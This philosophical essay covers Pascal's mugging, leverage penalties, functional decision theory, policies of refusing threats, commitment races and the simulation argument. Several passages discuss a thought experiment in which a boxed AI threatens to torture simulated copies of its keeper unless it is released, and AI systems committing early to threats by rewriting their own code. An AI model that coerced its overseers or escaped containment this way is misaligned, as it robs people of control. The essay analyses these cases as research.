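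Another possible solution is to lower the prior of any hypothesis that takes a lot of computation to run, as a simulation of 3^^^^3 people would. Yudkowsky calls this a hack and asks whether it is true. By the same rule, the galaxies are more likely to be lights painted on a backdrop than real stars, because a backdrop takes far less computation.

Bostrom (2009) retold the story with much smaller numbers and a reward in place of a threat, and Russell wrote a sequel in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022). In Bostrom's version, Pascal tells a mugger that he sees a 10⁻¹⁶ chance the mugger is honest about having magical powers. The mugger then offers him 10¹⁸ days of happy life for his wallet. Pascal hands it over because he values the wallet at one happy day and the offer at an expected hundred. Yudkowsky doesn't think this version poses a real difficulty, since he would give a random person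 less than a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of having such powers. But the mugger could have responded to a lower probability by offering more.

In the sequel, Pascal's friend Arnauld suggests that he allow for mistakes in estimating such small probabilities. Suppose half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest, half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and Pascal cannot tell which sort he has met. Whatever his first estimate, he should use the average, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. If he first estimates 10⁻¹⁶, he should halve it, and the mugger can compensate by doubling the offer. If he first estimates 10⁻²⁰, he should multiply it by about 5,000, which makes him more willing to deal with the muggers who look least honest. Allowing for error changes how much a mugger has to promise, but some promise is always large enough.

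### Hanson's leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson, in a comment on Yudkowsky's post, suggested doubting that any random person could affect what happens to so many people. He thought this more promising than looking for reasons to doubt that so many people could come to harm, as others had been doing. Center on Long-Term Risk's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016) quotes the comment and describes it as the most popular solution in the original discussion.

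Suppose the stranger's story is true of somebody, so that one person's decision about five dollars determines whether N other people die. Before considering any evidence about which of these N + 1 people you are, you should assign a probability of about 1/N to being the one who decides. Yudkowsky allows slightly more, because several people may share responsibility for an outcome, and a person's fate may depend on several decisions. If there are at most ten of each, the probability is at most 100/N. In general it is *k*/N, where *k* is a fairly small number that does not depend on N.

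Let S be your credence that the story is true of somebody. The number of deaths you should expect to prevent by paying is

S × (*k*/N) × N = *k*S

If the stranger multiplies the number of victims by ten, the harm becomes ten times as large but your chance of controlling it becomes ten times as small, so the number cancels out of the expected harm. Yudkowsky named this reduction in probability the leverage penalty.

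For the threat against 10³⁰ simulated people, let S be 10⁻²⁰ and *k* be 1, and assume that paying would certainly save everyone.

| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that paying would save them | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| Expected number of deaths prevented | 10,000,000,000 | 10⁻²⁰ |

If saving a life is worth $10 million, the penalty reduces the value of paying the stranger to a ten-trillionth of a dollar. He would have to produce further evidence with a likelihood ratio of fifty trillion to justify a payment of five dollars.

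The stranger has stopped you in particular, which would cancel the penalty if only the real decision-maker ever had that experience. The argument for keeping the penalty is that many other people would have the same experience. As Center on Long-Term Risk puts the argument, a universe with room for so many people would probably contain astronomical numbers who were facing liars or pranksters, or were dreaming or hallucinating. If their number grows in proportion to N, your chance of being the real decision-maker shrinks in proportion to N, even after you have heard the threat.

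So the size of the penalty depends on how common false threats would be in a very crowded universe. With a googolplex of people, there would almost certainly be enough of them, since even random misfirings in the brain would produce the experience many times over. With 10³⁰ people, this is less clear. If only one person in a trillion ever met a convincing fake, there would be 10¹⁸ fakes for each genuine case, and the penalty would be 10⁻¹⁸ instead of 10⁻³⁰. Paying would then prevent an expected 10⁻⁸ deaths and be worth about ten cents, which is still less than five dollars but a trillion times more than before.

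The stranger might also threaten to torture one person, rather than a crowd, for an immensely long time. The penalty can cover this if it counts periods of life instead of people, as Yudkowsky does in some of his calculations. Someone who faced 3^^^3 years of torture would spend almost none of her life deciding whether to prevent it, so she should think it very unlikely that she is making that decision now.

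### When the sky opens

Yudkowsky objects to the penalty mainly because it seems to rule out ever changing one's mind. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives for five dollars, and the listener refuses because she puts the chance of having so much influence at one in a googolplex. A gap edged with blue fire then opens in the sky, and people in the next street start screaming. The listener now accepts that the stranger has power over the world, but she is still just as sure that her five dollars will not save a googolplex of people.

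On her own terms she is calculating correctly. To overcome odds of a googolplex to one she would need more than a googol bits of evidence, and her eyes send her brain roughly a million bits a second. Besides, the chance that her neurons have rearranged themselves to fake the whole scene will always be greater than one in a googolplex. The stranger gives up and vanishes. (The title refers to the Muggles of the Harry Potter books, who have no magic.)

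Yudkowsky then describes a physicist who finds simple equations that fit all the observations of dark energy. A colleague works out that if they are true, our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people. People alive now would then have influence over a googolplex of lives, so he tells her that the equations must be false. The penalty has led him to reject good physics because of what the physics would allow people to do, even though the case involves no stranger or magic.

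When the numbers are less extreme, evidence can outweigh the penalty. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that the hundred billion humans who have lived so far will determine what happens to about 10⁸⁰ centuries of future life. The penalty gives this a prior of about 10⁻⁶⁸, which 226 bits of evidence would overcome. If nearly all of those future lives are quite unlike ours, looking around a room on Earth provides that much evidence. The penalty only requires people to think their experiences are at least as rare as the influence they believe they have.

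He also found a partial answer to the case of the burning sky. Beforehand, the listener would have given this sight a probability below one in a billion. If it was certain to happen given the stranger's story, seeing it raises her credence in the story from 1/N to at least a billion divided by N. With N lives at stake, the expected value of paying is then at least a billion lives, whatever number the stranger names. She therefore hands over the money while still believing that he is almost certainly lying. Yudkowsky finds this "a bit suspicious" but less stupid than refusing.

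The answer works only because the listener starts at 1/N, which ignores how improbable the story itself is. Yudkowsky says elsewhere in the same post that a prior needs both a leverage penalty and a complexity penalty. With the leverage penalty alone, each possible number of victims adds about one life to the expected value of paying, and because there are infinitely many possible numbers, the total is infinite. But if the story also has a complexity penalty of 10⁻²⁰, as in the earlier example, evidence of a billion to one makes paying worth only 10⁻¹¹ lives, or about a hundredth of a cent. The listener would again refuse under a burning sky, unless the sight was much stronger evidence than a billion to one.

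Yudkowsky says he would actually stop trusting his prior. Someone whose probabilities were well founded should almost never see strong evidence for a particular claim that she had put at 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If she does, the likeliest explanation is that she made a mistake in arriving at that number, and she should look for the mistake instead of multiplying. The stranger replies that any sight can multiply the odds only by some finite amount, so if a burning sky would persuade her, her credence in his story cannot be as low as one in 3^^^3. Her credence may still be minute, but with 3^^^3 lives at stake, it would make paying now well worth it. Yudkowsky answers that the stranger has to show her the burning sky, not just ask her to imagine it. He admits that this is not strictly coherent, but defends it on the ground that no real agent can work out everything its beliefs imply. He still calls the proposal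 weak and expects someone to find holes in it.

None of this is a reason to give more weight to a stranger who only talks. The penalty gives the wrong answer when the evidence is overwhelming, and on the earlier figures the stranger's evidence favors his claim by at most 10,000 to one.

### A push towards believing in an owner

The penalty on influence can make it harder to dismiss simulators along with the stranger. People who seem to live at the beginning of a vast future seem to have enormous influence over it. The hypothesis that they live in ancestor simulations explains the same experiences while giving them far less influence, so the penalty can push them towards thinking that they are simulated.

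Seeming to live an ordinary life on Earth could be strong evidence of being in a simulation. Suppose an agent treats herself as a random draw from 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, of which 10¹¹ belong to people on the real Earth. In a universe without ancestor simulations, the chance that she would seem to live an ordinary life on Earth is 10⁻⁶⁹. If there are 10²⁰ simulated histories for each real one, and the total amount of life is the same, the chance is about 10⁻⁴⁹. Her observation would then favour the second universe by a factor of 10²⁰. Even if she had given that universe a prior of only one in a million, she should end up almost certain that she is in a simulation.

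Yudkowsky denies that the leverage penalty forces anyone to accept this when the stakes are as small as 10⁸⁰. If you don't already believe that there are many simulations, he says, your experiences are strong evidence that you are one of the rare people on the real Earth. He treats whether those experiences are also evidence for simulations as a separate question, and he seems right to do so. The factor of 10²⁰ comes from the assumption that she might have been anyone, including people whose lives are nothing like hers. Under double halfing, she would not become more confident that she is in the second universe, because both universes contain someone like her.

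Center on Long-Term Risk uses the simulation argument in place of the penalty. If most people who seem to have enormous influence are in simulations, their influence is mostly an illusion, so the prior does not need a special rule.

Even an agent who comes to believe that someone probably runs her world has little more reason than before to pay the stranger. She has learned nothing to suggest that whoever runs it would appear in it and ask for five dollars.

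### Capping the harm or ignoring the odds

An agent can also dismiss the stranger without a leverage penalty. In *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for treating a claim about how much good an act would do as a measurement that may contain a large error. Suppose the good that acts really do follows a normal distribution around zero, with a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims that an act will do X units of good. If the typical error in such claims is E, the best estimate of the true value is X/(1 + E²). A claim with no support might have a typical error as large as the claim itself, which gives X/(1 + X²), or roughly 1/X for large X. A claim of a million then yields an estimate of only about a millionth, and larger claims yield even less.

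The normal distribution provides this protection because it assigns almost no probability to extreme values. The probability it gives to an act being more than 40 times as good as a typical one is less than 10⁻³⁴⁹. Someone who took that figure seriously would resemble the listener under the burning sky, but at stakes that people meet in ordinary life. A distribution that assigned more probability to extreme values would be more realistic but give less protection.

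Another option is to limit how bad an outcome can be. Suppose the listener thinks that no catastrophe can be more than a trillion times as bad as one death. If the listener's credence in the stranger's threat is 10⁻²⁰, the expected harm is at most a hundred-millionth of a death, whatever number he names.

Limiting badness in this way causes problems when the danger is real. Suppose the badness of *n* deaths is proportional to *n*/(*n* + 10¹²), which approaches a limit as *n* grows. A thousand trillion deaths are then hardly worse than a hundred trillion. Offered a choice between a hundred trillion certain deaths and a 99% chance of ten times as many, the listener should choose the second for the 1% chance that nobody dies. Her concern for the people around her also depends on what has happened elsewhere. If a thousand trillion people have already died in a distant galaxy, each new death on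 Earth adds only about a millionth as much badness as it otherwise would.

She could instead ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. But small risks add up. A manufacturer who followed this rule could sell a billion gadgets, each with a one-in-ten-million chance of killing its owner, and treat the danger as zero, although he should expect about a hundred deaths. To avoid this, he would have to consider all the gadgets together. He would then need a principle for deciding which risks to group, and the listener would need one that never groups this threat with enough others to exceed the threshold.

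Philosophers have not found a theory without such drawbacks, for a simple reason. A 99% chance that ten people die seems worse than one certain death. A 98.01% chance that a hundred people die seems worse again. Each step multiplies the deaths by ten and the probability by 0.99, and after about 4,600 steps the probability is below 10⁻²⁰. Anyone who accepts every step, and accepts that "worse than" is transitive (if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C), has to conclude that this minute chance of disaster is worse than one certain death. Beckstead and Thomas proved a general version of this result. Any theory has to let tiny chances of huge outcomes dominate, reject a step that looks obviously right, or deny that "worse than" is transitive.

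Philosophers call the first of these options fanaticism. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, examined two recent arguments for it, one by Beckstead and Thomas and one by Wilkinson, and found neither persuasive. Beckstead and Thomas's argument appeals to the odd way other views, including a limit on badness, make choices depend on distant places and times. The question is still open, and people can reasonably disagree about which drawback is the least bad.

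An advantage of the leverage penalty is that the listener doesn't have to reject any of the 4,600 steps, since they all take the probabilities as given. She can agree that a real 10⁻²⁰ chance of preventing 10³⁰ deaths would be worth five dollars, but deny that the stranger has given her that chance. Critics may suspect that she has adjusted her beliefs to avoid a conclusion she dislikes. She can reply that 10³⁰ people can't all be the one person the others depend on, and that this would be true even if nobody had ever made such a threat.

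### When the victims are copies of you

These defences do not help Dr. Evil, mainly because his evidence is excellent. He also has no unusual leverage to penalise, since he and Dup each decide only what happens to themselves. A limit on how bad an outcome can be doesn't help, because the harm is the torture of one person. If Elga is right, the probability that he is Dup is one half, which is too high for any sensible threshold to exclude.

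The stranger in the street can try to give his threat some of this force. He could say that he is running 10³⁰ copies of the listener, all hearing this same speech, and that he will torture every copy who refuses to pay. This claim is as easy to invent as the original one, so her credence that the copies exist should still be tiny, say 10⁻²⁰. But the leverage penalty no longer applies, because each copy's decision affects only that copy.

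Whether she can ignore him now depends on her rule for self-locating belief, as it did for the keeper of the boxed AI. If her initial credence in the claim is 10⁻²⁰, thirding should leave her almost certain that she is one of the 10³⁰ copies. Under double halfing, her credence that she is a copy stays at about 10⁻²⁰, and she can keep her five dollars unless she thinks the torture is more than 10²⁰ times as bad as losing the money.

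## The case for refusing threats as a policy

Dr. Evil believes the Force's threat, but he could still refuse to surrender, reasoning that people threaten those they expect to yield. An agent who reasons this way can accept that the threatener has the power he claims and intends to use it.

When Armstrong posted his story of the boxed AI, one reader said they would press the reset button every time. An AI that knew such a person well enough to simulate them would predict this and have no reason to make the threat or carry it out. Another reader thought it obvious that people should ignore blackmail and accept trades that benefit both sides, but did not know how to derive the rule because it relied on parts of decision theory that nobody had yet worked out.

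### Threats and offers

An agent who follows this rule must be able to tell threats from offers. A natural test is what the other party would have done if the agent had been unable to respond. A baker who gives no bread to people who don't pay would also have given none to a customer who couldn't respond, so he is making an offer. A kidnapper would not have seized a child whose parents he could never reach, so he is making a threat. In general, a proposal is a threat if refusing it leaves the agent worse off than if she had been unable to respond. It is an offer if refusing leaves her no worse off than that and accepting makes her better off.

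The test is hard to apply when nobody knows why the other party acted. One reader of Armstrong's story imagined an AI that creates a billion beings, starts torturing them, and offers to stop if the agent meets a demand. If the AI started the torture to get what it demands, the agent should refuse. If it enjoys torture, it would have tortured them anyway, and the agent might reasonably give in to make it stop. Someone replied that the AI might have decided a billion years ago to enjoy torture so that it could make such offers later. Whether it is making a threat then depends on whether we imagine the agent being unable to respond only now or since before that decision.

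Readers also disagreed about the baseline. Some thought it obvious that we should compare a demand with what happens when each side pursues its own goals and ignores the other. Others thought nothing in decision theory picks out this outcome. Someone who could make 1,000 paperclips and offers to make 100 could equally be described as threatening to make 900 fewer than he could.

Simulations make the difficulty worse. Suppose an owner announces that she will switch off the world unless its people worship her. If she would otherwise have left it running, this is a threat. If she was about to switch it off to save electricity, she is offering to keep it running in exchange for worship. The people inside can't tell which, because they don't know what she would otherwise have done. Dup's case is stranger, because the Force would never have built him if he had been unable to respond, so to apply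 the test he would have to compare being tortured with never having existed.

Some theorists have tried to avoid drawing the line by asking how two reasonable parties would divide the gains from a deal, but several standard answers reward the ability to do harm. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* describes a family of solutions in which each side's share depends on an imaginary contest where it tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other side's. If two people can share $100 by agreeing and get nothing otherwise, these solutions give each of them $50. If one can also inflict $40 of damage on the other at no cost to himself, he wins the imaginary contest by $40 and the split becomes $70 to $30, even if he never does the damage or mentions it.

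A later proposal, the ROSE value, gives the same split however much damage each party could do by pressing a destructive button. One odd result is that if a baker has already made a loaf and can only sell it to Alice or throw it away, Alice should pay him one cent, so he would do better to agree a price before baking. The proposal was also still vulnerable to some conditional threats, and work on a replacement was unfinished. The ROSE value is progress towards the missing derivation, but it describes how to divide gains between parties who both accept it, and a threatener may not accept it.

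### When a threat pays

Suppose a threatener gains *g* if the target yields, pays *c* to punish her if she doesn't, and expects her to yield with probability *q*. The threat is worth making only if

*qg* > (1 − *q*)*c*

which means that *q* must be greater than *c*/(*g* + *c*). A target who wants to deter him doesn't have to refuse every time, as long as he expects her to yield less often than this.

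How often victims must pay for a threat to be worth making varies widely. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe a blackmailer who has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it. Her gain *g* is $1,000 and her cost *c* is $1,000,000, so she should run the program only if she is more than 99.9% sure that the victim will pay.

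The Philosophy Defense Force has much less to lose, since building and torturing Dup is a small burden compared with the destruction of the Earth. If *g* is a million times *c*, the threat is worth making whenever the chance that Dr. Evil will surrender exceeds about one in a million. For a simulator with computing power to spare, *c* may be almost zero. A general reputation for stubbornness won't deter threateners like these, because they have to be nearly certain that the agent will refuse. But a threatener who can copy someone's mind is unusually well placed to find out what that person will do.

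The formula covers only threateners who would punish refusal. A bluffer never incurs *c*, so he may as well threaten everyone. A policy of refusal therefore won't stop strangers in the street from asking for five dollars, but if they are bluffing, refusing them brings no punishment.

Committed punishers are more troublesome because they punish refusal even when they knew beforehand that the threat would fail. In an example with invented numbers, an agent must choose a policy before she meets 100 threateners who respond to incentives and *k* committed punishers. She loses 10 for each demand she meets and 100 for each punishment. If she chooses to comply, all of them threaten her and she loses 10(100 + *k*). If she chooses to refuse, the 100 who respond to incentives leave her alone and she loses 100*k*.

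| Committed punishers | Cost of complying | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 500 |
| 11 | 1,110 | 1,100 |
| 12 | 1,120 | 1,200 |
| 50 | 1,500 | 5,000 |

Refusing is better as long as *k* is at most 11, but that limit depends on the other numbers. If she loses 10,000 from each punishment, a single committed punisher makes refusing the worse policy, because she loses 10,000 by refusing and 1,010 by yielding. If the punishment stays at its original size but five of the 100 ordinary threateners wrongly expect her to yield, and punish her when she doesn't, she loses an extra 500 by refusing, and refusing is better only while *k* is at most five.

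If she gives in only to the committed punishers, everybody else will make the same commitment, or convincingly pretend they have, if they can. She will then end up giving in to everyone.

### Once the threat has arrived

So far the agent has chosen her policy in advance. Now suppose that she never chose one, or that the threatener misjudged her, and she has already received the letter.

If she follows causal decision theory, she will pay. In the blackmail case the program has already been started, and nothing she does now can change that, so she can either pay and lose $1,000 or refuse and lose $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a blackmailer who can predict this reasoning will know that she is a safe target. They add that a causal decision theorist would gladly pay beforehand for a way to commit herself to refusing. She will also pay if she follows evidential decision theory,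 since she would still take the letter as given.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory. Under it, an agent considers what would follow from each answer her decision procedure could give, including any effect on people who have predicted that answer. If her procedure would have her pay on receiving a blackmail letter, the blackmailer predicts this, sends the letter, and collects $1,000. If it would have her refuse, the blackmailer predicts that and almost certainly never runs the program. The second outcome is better, so she should refuse even after receiving the letter. Updateless decision theory supports refusing more directly, because refusing looked like the best policy before any letter came.

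The advice depends on how accurate the blackmailer's predictions are. Suppose she wrongly expects a refuser to pay with probability *e*. A policy of refusing then costs $1,000,000 × *e* on average, and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so the agent should refuse if *e* is below 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a 0.09% error rate, at which refusing costs $900. They also say that the agent should pay at 0.011%, but this appears to be a slip for 0.11%, because refusing would cost only $110 at 0.011%.

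For Dr. Evil, then, it matters whether the Force based its decision to build Dup on a prediction of his response. If it would have built Dup anyway, a policy of refusal gains him nothing, and under both theories he should surrender if he minds the torture enough. If it would have built Dup only after predicting surrender, and it rarely makes mistakes, functional decision theory can favor launching, even though he knows that a duplicate exists and thinks there is a 50% chance that he is the duplicate.

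### Whether refusing is rational

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper on functional decision theory for a journal and recommended major revisions. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and the victim knows he'll never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anybody else. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. He considers it irrelevant that a different sort of person would probably not have received the demand: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He concedes that neither side can prove its case from premises the other accepts.

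Yudkowsky and Soares argue that agents who follow functional decision theory end up richer. Schwarz replies that this depends on whom we compare. Among people who have already received a blackmail letter, those who pay do far better. But people who would refuse may do better in the population as a whole, because they receive fewer letters. The second comparison seems the right one for an engineer deciding what sort of agent to build. But the engineer also has to know what the agent will meet, since someone might set out to punish anyone who follows functional decision theory.

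Yudkowsky and Soares regard that last case as unfair. They claim an advantage for their theory only in problems where the outcome depends on how the agent behaves in the problem, not on which theory she uses to decide. They admit they have no precise definition of fairness. This gap is serious for simulator threats, because a simulator can inspect an agent's reasoning as easily as her acts. An owner who dislikes stubborn people could punish them without ever making a demand.

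Schwarz also describes a case in which he thinks followers of functional decision theory do worse even though no one sets out to punish them. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, he would probably not exist, and he values existing even if he is miserable. So under the theory, he should have children and be miserable. Dup may be in a similar position. He exists only because the Force hoped that someone with Dr. Evil's mind would surrender. If he is glad to be alive and expects to be safe after surrendering, the theory that was supposed to make him refuse could imply that he should surrender.

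Schwarz prefers to get the benefits of refusal by changing what agents want. A proud man who would rather ruin himself and his blackmailer than submit has an ordinary causal reason to refuse, and blackmailers who know him will leave him alone. In the example with the committed punishers, a refuser would need to value defiance at more than 90 to choose a punishment of 100 over a demand of 10. People may be that proud, but if the torture is a thousand times as bad as surrender, they would have to value defiance 999 times as strongly as they dislike surrendering, and few people do.

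Another difficulty is that functional decision theory asks an agent to suppose something impossible. Her decision procedure is a mathematical function, and if it outputs "refuse", then supposing that it outputs "pay" is like supposing that 7 is even. Schwarz notes that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, so she couldn't use the supposition to work out what the blackmailer would have done. Yudkowsky and Soares work around this by taking as given a diagram of which events depend on the function's output. They say that finding a way to derive such diagrams is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. For now, someone has to draw the diagram by hand before the theory yields the rule against paying blackmailers.

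### What planning ahead can change

Pascal's planning in Russell's dialogue seems at first to count against refusing threats as a policy. Arnauld warns Pascal that a gang of muggers is preying on people who maximise expected utility, and urges him to decide now how he will respond to the next one. Pascal agrees and promises to bind himself to his plan, but then works out that planning "changes nothing". For each way a mugger might look, he already has a conditional credence that a mugger who looks like that is honest, and if he updates by Bayes' rule when they meet, that will be his new credence. So any offer that would seem worth accepting then also seems worth accepting now, on the supposition that he will meet such a mugger. Only the prospect of making mistakes about his probabilities gives him a reason to plan differently.

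The reasoning is correct for the case Russell describes. A plan's value is the probability of each situation the agent might face times the value of what she would do in it, added up over all the situations. If her plan affects neither the probabilities nor the outcomes of her acts, she can't do better than choose the best act for each situation separately. Blackmail is different because the plan affects how likely she is to receive the letter. Schwarz's *A plan you shouldn't follow (even if you think you will)* gives another example, in which a psychologist predicts which box the agent would take and puts money in the boxes accordingly. There, the plan with the highest expected utility can include acts that don't themselves maximize expected utility.

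Arnauld's gang chooses its victims by how they reason, so a reputation for refusing might well keep the muggers away. But Pascal doesn't want that, because they are making him offers. When Arnauld tells Pascal he'll lose his wallet again tomorrow, Pascal calls it good news. A reputation for refusing is useful only to someone who would rather not meet the other party, which is one reason the line between threats and offers matters.

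Suppose the mugger makes a threat instead of an offer. With the same numbers as before, refusing a threat of 10¹⁸ days of misery carries an expected loss of 100 days, against one day for handing over the wallet. If muggers with real powers approached known refusers less than a hundredth as often as they approached people who pay, refusing would be the better policy. For a threat of 10²⁰ days, they would have to approach refusers less than one ten-thousandth as often. For a threat involving 3^^^^3 people, no reputation for refusing could deter muggers enough. A policy of refusal can protect an agent from moderately large threats, but for the largest ones she still needs some reason to think the probability is low, or some limit on how bad an outcome can be.

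### Keeping to a plan that has become worse

Even if refusing was the best plan, one can ask why the agent should stick to it when she would now do better by giving in. Two decision theorists, Anthony DiGiovanni and Wei Dai, argued about this in the comments on Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), which proposes a pledge that people would have to honour long after the danger had passed. Wei Dai, who is closely linked with updateless decision theory, doubted that anyone could make such a pledge. He compared it to a child shouting at his future self to spend all his money on comic books, which the adult would just ignore.

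DiGiovanni agreed, and asked why an agent's later self would be any more willing to honour a commitment to updateless decision theory. Wei Dai answered that he no longer fully endorsed the theory, though he knew of no better one. If his later self followed something like it, he said, it would be because he then thought it was right, not because he had promised to.

DiGiovanni said that he cares only about the real world, not about worlds that might have existed but don't. Wei Dai was puzzled about why a sensible person with this view would ever want to overrule his later self, who knows more about the real world. DiGiovanni answered with Parfit's hitchhiker, a well-known case in which a driver finds a man dying in the desert and will take him to the city only if he predicts that the man will pay him once they arrive. In the desert, the man wants to be someone who pays, but once he is safe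 at the cash machine, he would be better off keeping his money. He knows more by then, but he also has different incentives.

That seems to answer the puzzle. The earlier self wants to overrule the later one because the driver is responding to what the later one will do, whether or not the later one is better informed. But this explains only why the earlier self wants to overrule the later one. It doesn't give the man at the cash machine a reason to pay, or Dr. Evil a reason to refuse once Dup exists.

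DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, argues that there is no such reason. He follows Brian Hedden's view that rationality applies to a person at a time, so "you" today and "you" tomorrow are separate decision-makers who happen to share most of their values. On this view, your earlier self can bind your later self if it has a means of doing so, and often should. But merely intending to refuse does not bind your later self, just as declaring your support for a social norm does not oblige other people to follow it. He answers the objection that refusing is the policy that makes you richest by saying that this is true only from the perspective of someone who doesn't yet know what has happened.

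Some people feel that abandoning a plan is irrational in itself. In *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, Doody suggests that this feeling comes from our desire to tell flattering but plausible stories about ourselves. If you pay a nickel to swap your banana for an apple and then another nickel to swap back, you look foolish. Such sequences strike us as irrational, on this account, when we had a chance to hide something unflattering and didn't take it. If so, the embarrassment of giving in to a threat after vowing to refuse is poor evidence that giving in is a mistake.

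DiGiovanni grants that it might help to convince yourself in advance that updateless decision theory is true. But he worries that in practice people will mistake an intention for a commitment and count on benefits that only a real commitment brings. Going to the gym is a poor comparison, because once you have worked up the willpower to get there, working out doesn't seem that much worse than going home, whereas refusing under threat of torture gets no easier when the moment comes. A threatener who can simulate the agent would see whether her resolve holds, so a fake commitment would not deter him, and she would suffer whatever she did next.

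The agent therefore needs a settled disposition to refuse threats. Horowitz (2025) draws a similar distinction about belief in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, arguing that Bayesian updating looks like a bad plan by the standards we naturally apply to plans, but is a good disposition to have. The agent's disposition must hold even when she can see that it has failed to protect her.

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied accepts for the sake of argument that refusing at that point is irrational, but still recommends it. Schmied proposes making one general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to beforehand. An agent who has made this commitment refuses blackmail out of loyalty to her past self, much as someone gets up early because he told himself to the night before. This avoids claiming that she can change the past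 or that refusing is rational.

Schmied follows the idea to an unpleasant conclusion with a version of a case by the philosopher William MacAskill. The last person in the universe has to open one of two transparent boxes. Opening the right-hand box will cover his home in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left-hand box contains a live bomb that will burn him to death if he opens it. A predictor, now dead, put the bomb there only because it predicted that he would choose the right-hand box, and it makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion times. Beforehand, the best policy is to choose the left-hand box, since it would almost certainly be empty and he would avoid the glitter. The commitment therefore requires him to open the box even when he can see the bomb. Schmied thinks it is an empirical question whether anybody could do this. A threatener has to judge whether a refuser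 could keep such a commitment, and most people surely could not.

### Races to commit first

Threateners can make commitments too. Another reader replied to the one who would always reset the AI that the AI might already have committed itself to threatening people no matter what they had resolved to do. The keeper would then refuse, the AI would carry out the threat, and both would be worse off. The advantage seems to go to whoever commits first and lets the other side know.

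Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents who choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. In a game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Agents like these therefore have an incentive to commit as early as possible, before thinking carefully about what they are committing to.

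Kokotajlo uses "first" to refer to the order in which agents learn about each other while they are still deciding, not to clock time. An agent who learns what her opponent has committed to before making her own commitment will adapt to it and lose, so she may do better not to find out. One of Armstrong's readers asked why a keeper would bother to verify that an AI had bound itself, when he would be better off if the AI couldn't bind itself. Someone suggested that the AI might have committed itself to punishing people who refused to check. But the keeper would need some reason to believe that too, and he could also decline to check it.

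Updateless decision theory doesn't remove the incentive to race to commit first. *Open-minded updatelessness* says that agents with a reputation for being updateless have a strategic advantage in such a race over agents who adapt to what they learn. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a great many commitments at once. Someone who does it early relies on whatever she believes at the time, including her guess about how many committed punishers there are. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and says he is now glad he couldn't actually commit to anything.

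He expects the problem to be worse for AI systems than for people. People can rarely bind themselves for life, but a program might do so by altering its own code, and other programs might be able to verify the change. Threats are fairly rare in human society partly because victims retaliate and reputations matter, but these may not restrain a sufficiently powerful AI. However, if most agents refuse threats on principle, bullying wastes resources and provokes fights, so agents gain less by committing to it early. One proposed remedy is a compulsory delay during which each agent can withdraw its commitment after seeing what the others have committed to. This would require a way to enforce the delay on everyone.

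Two agents can also ruin each other when neither intends to threaten anybody. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to resist and heavily punish bullying, but define it differently. The first regards any demand beyond the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, where that solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The second uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. Suppose they have $100 to divide, and the first AI has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives it $50, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it about $33. If it asks for $50, it believes it is asking for a fair share, but the second AI regards the demand as bullying and has already committed to refusing it and punishing the first heavily.

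## Whether cheap simulations make it likelier that you are simulated

An agent's policy on threats doesn't tell her whether her world has an owner. The usual reason for thinking that it has one is that simulations look cheap. The inference has four steps:

1. A civilisation with enough computing power could simulate people like us at almost no cost.
2. So some civilisations run enormous numbers of these simulations.
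3. So simulated people far outnumber unsimulated people with experiences like ours.
4. So I am probably simulated.

Bostrom argues for the first step and thinks the fourth would follow from the third, but he does not endorse the second or the third. In his online guide to the debate, *The Simulation Argument*, he says we currently lack grounds for ruling out any of his three alternatives.

Running ancestor simulations ourselves would give us some reason to think we are simulated. It would show that a civilisation at our level can survive long enough to run them and can want to, which counts against the first two alternatives and leaves the third. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that there is no significant chance that we will one day run ancestor simulations unless we are living in one now. Thomas attributes to both Bostrom (2006) and the philosopher Preston Greene (2020) the claim that anyone who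 found such simulations under way, or was about to start them, should become confident of being in a simulation.

The constraint alone requires less than this. Suppose someone is 40% confident that she lives in base reality and that her descendants will run vast numbers of ancestor simulations, 59% confident that she lives in base reality and they won't, and 1% confident that she is simulated. If Bostrom is right, she has to give up nearly all of the 40%, because in a history with so many simulations almost nobody with experiences like hers lives in base reality. She could move it to being simulated, which would raise her credence in that to about 41%. Or she could decide that her descendants will never run the simulations and divide the 40% in proportion to her other two credences, which would raise her credence in being simulated to only about 1.7%.

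Once she sees the simulations running, she can no longer take the second way out, which is why the discovery seems such powerful evidence.

### Simulations that could not contain us

If the agent is living in a simulation, the computer running it is in another world that she has never seen. The simulations she observes in her own world are therefore not the ones she might be living in.

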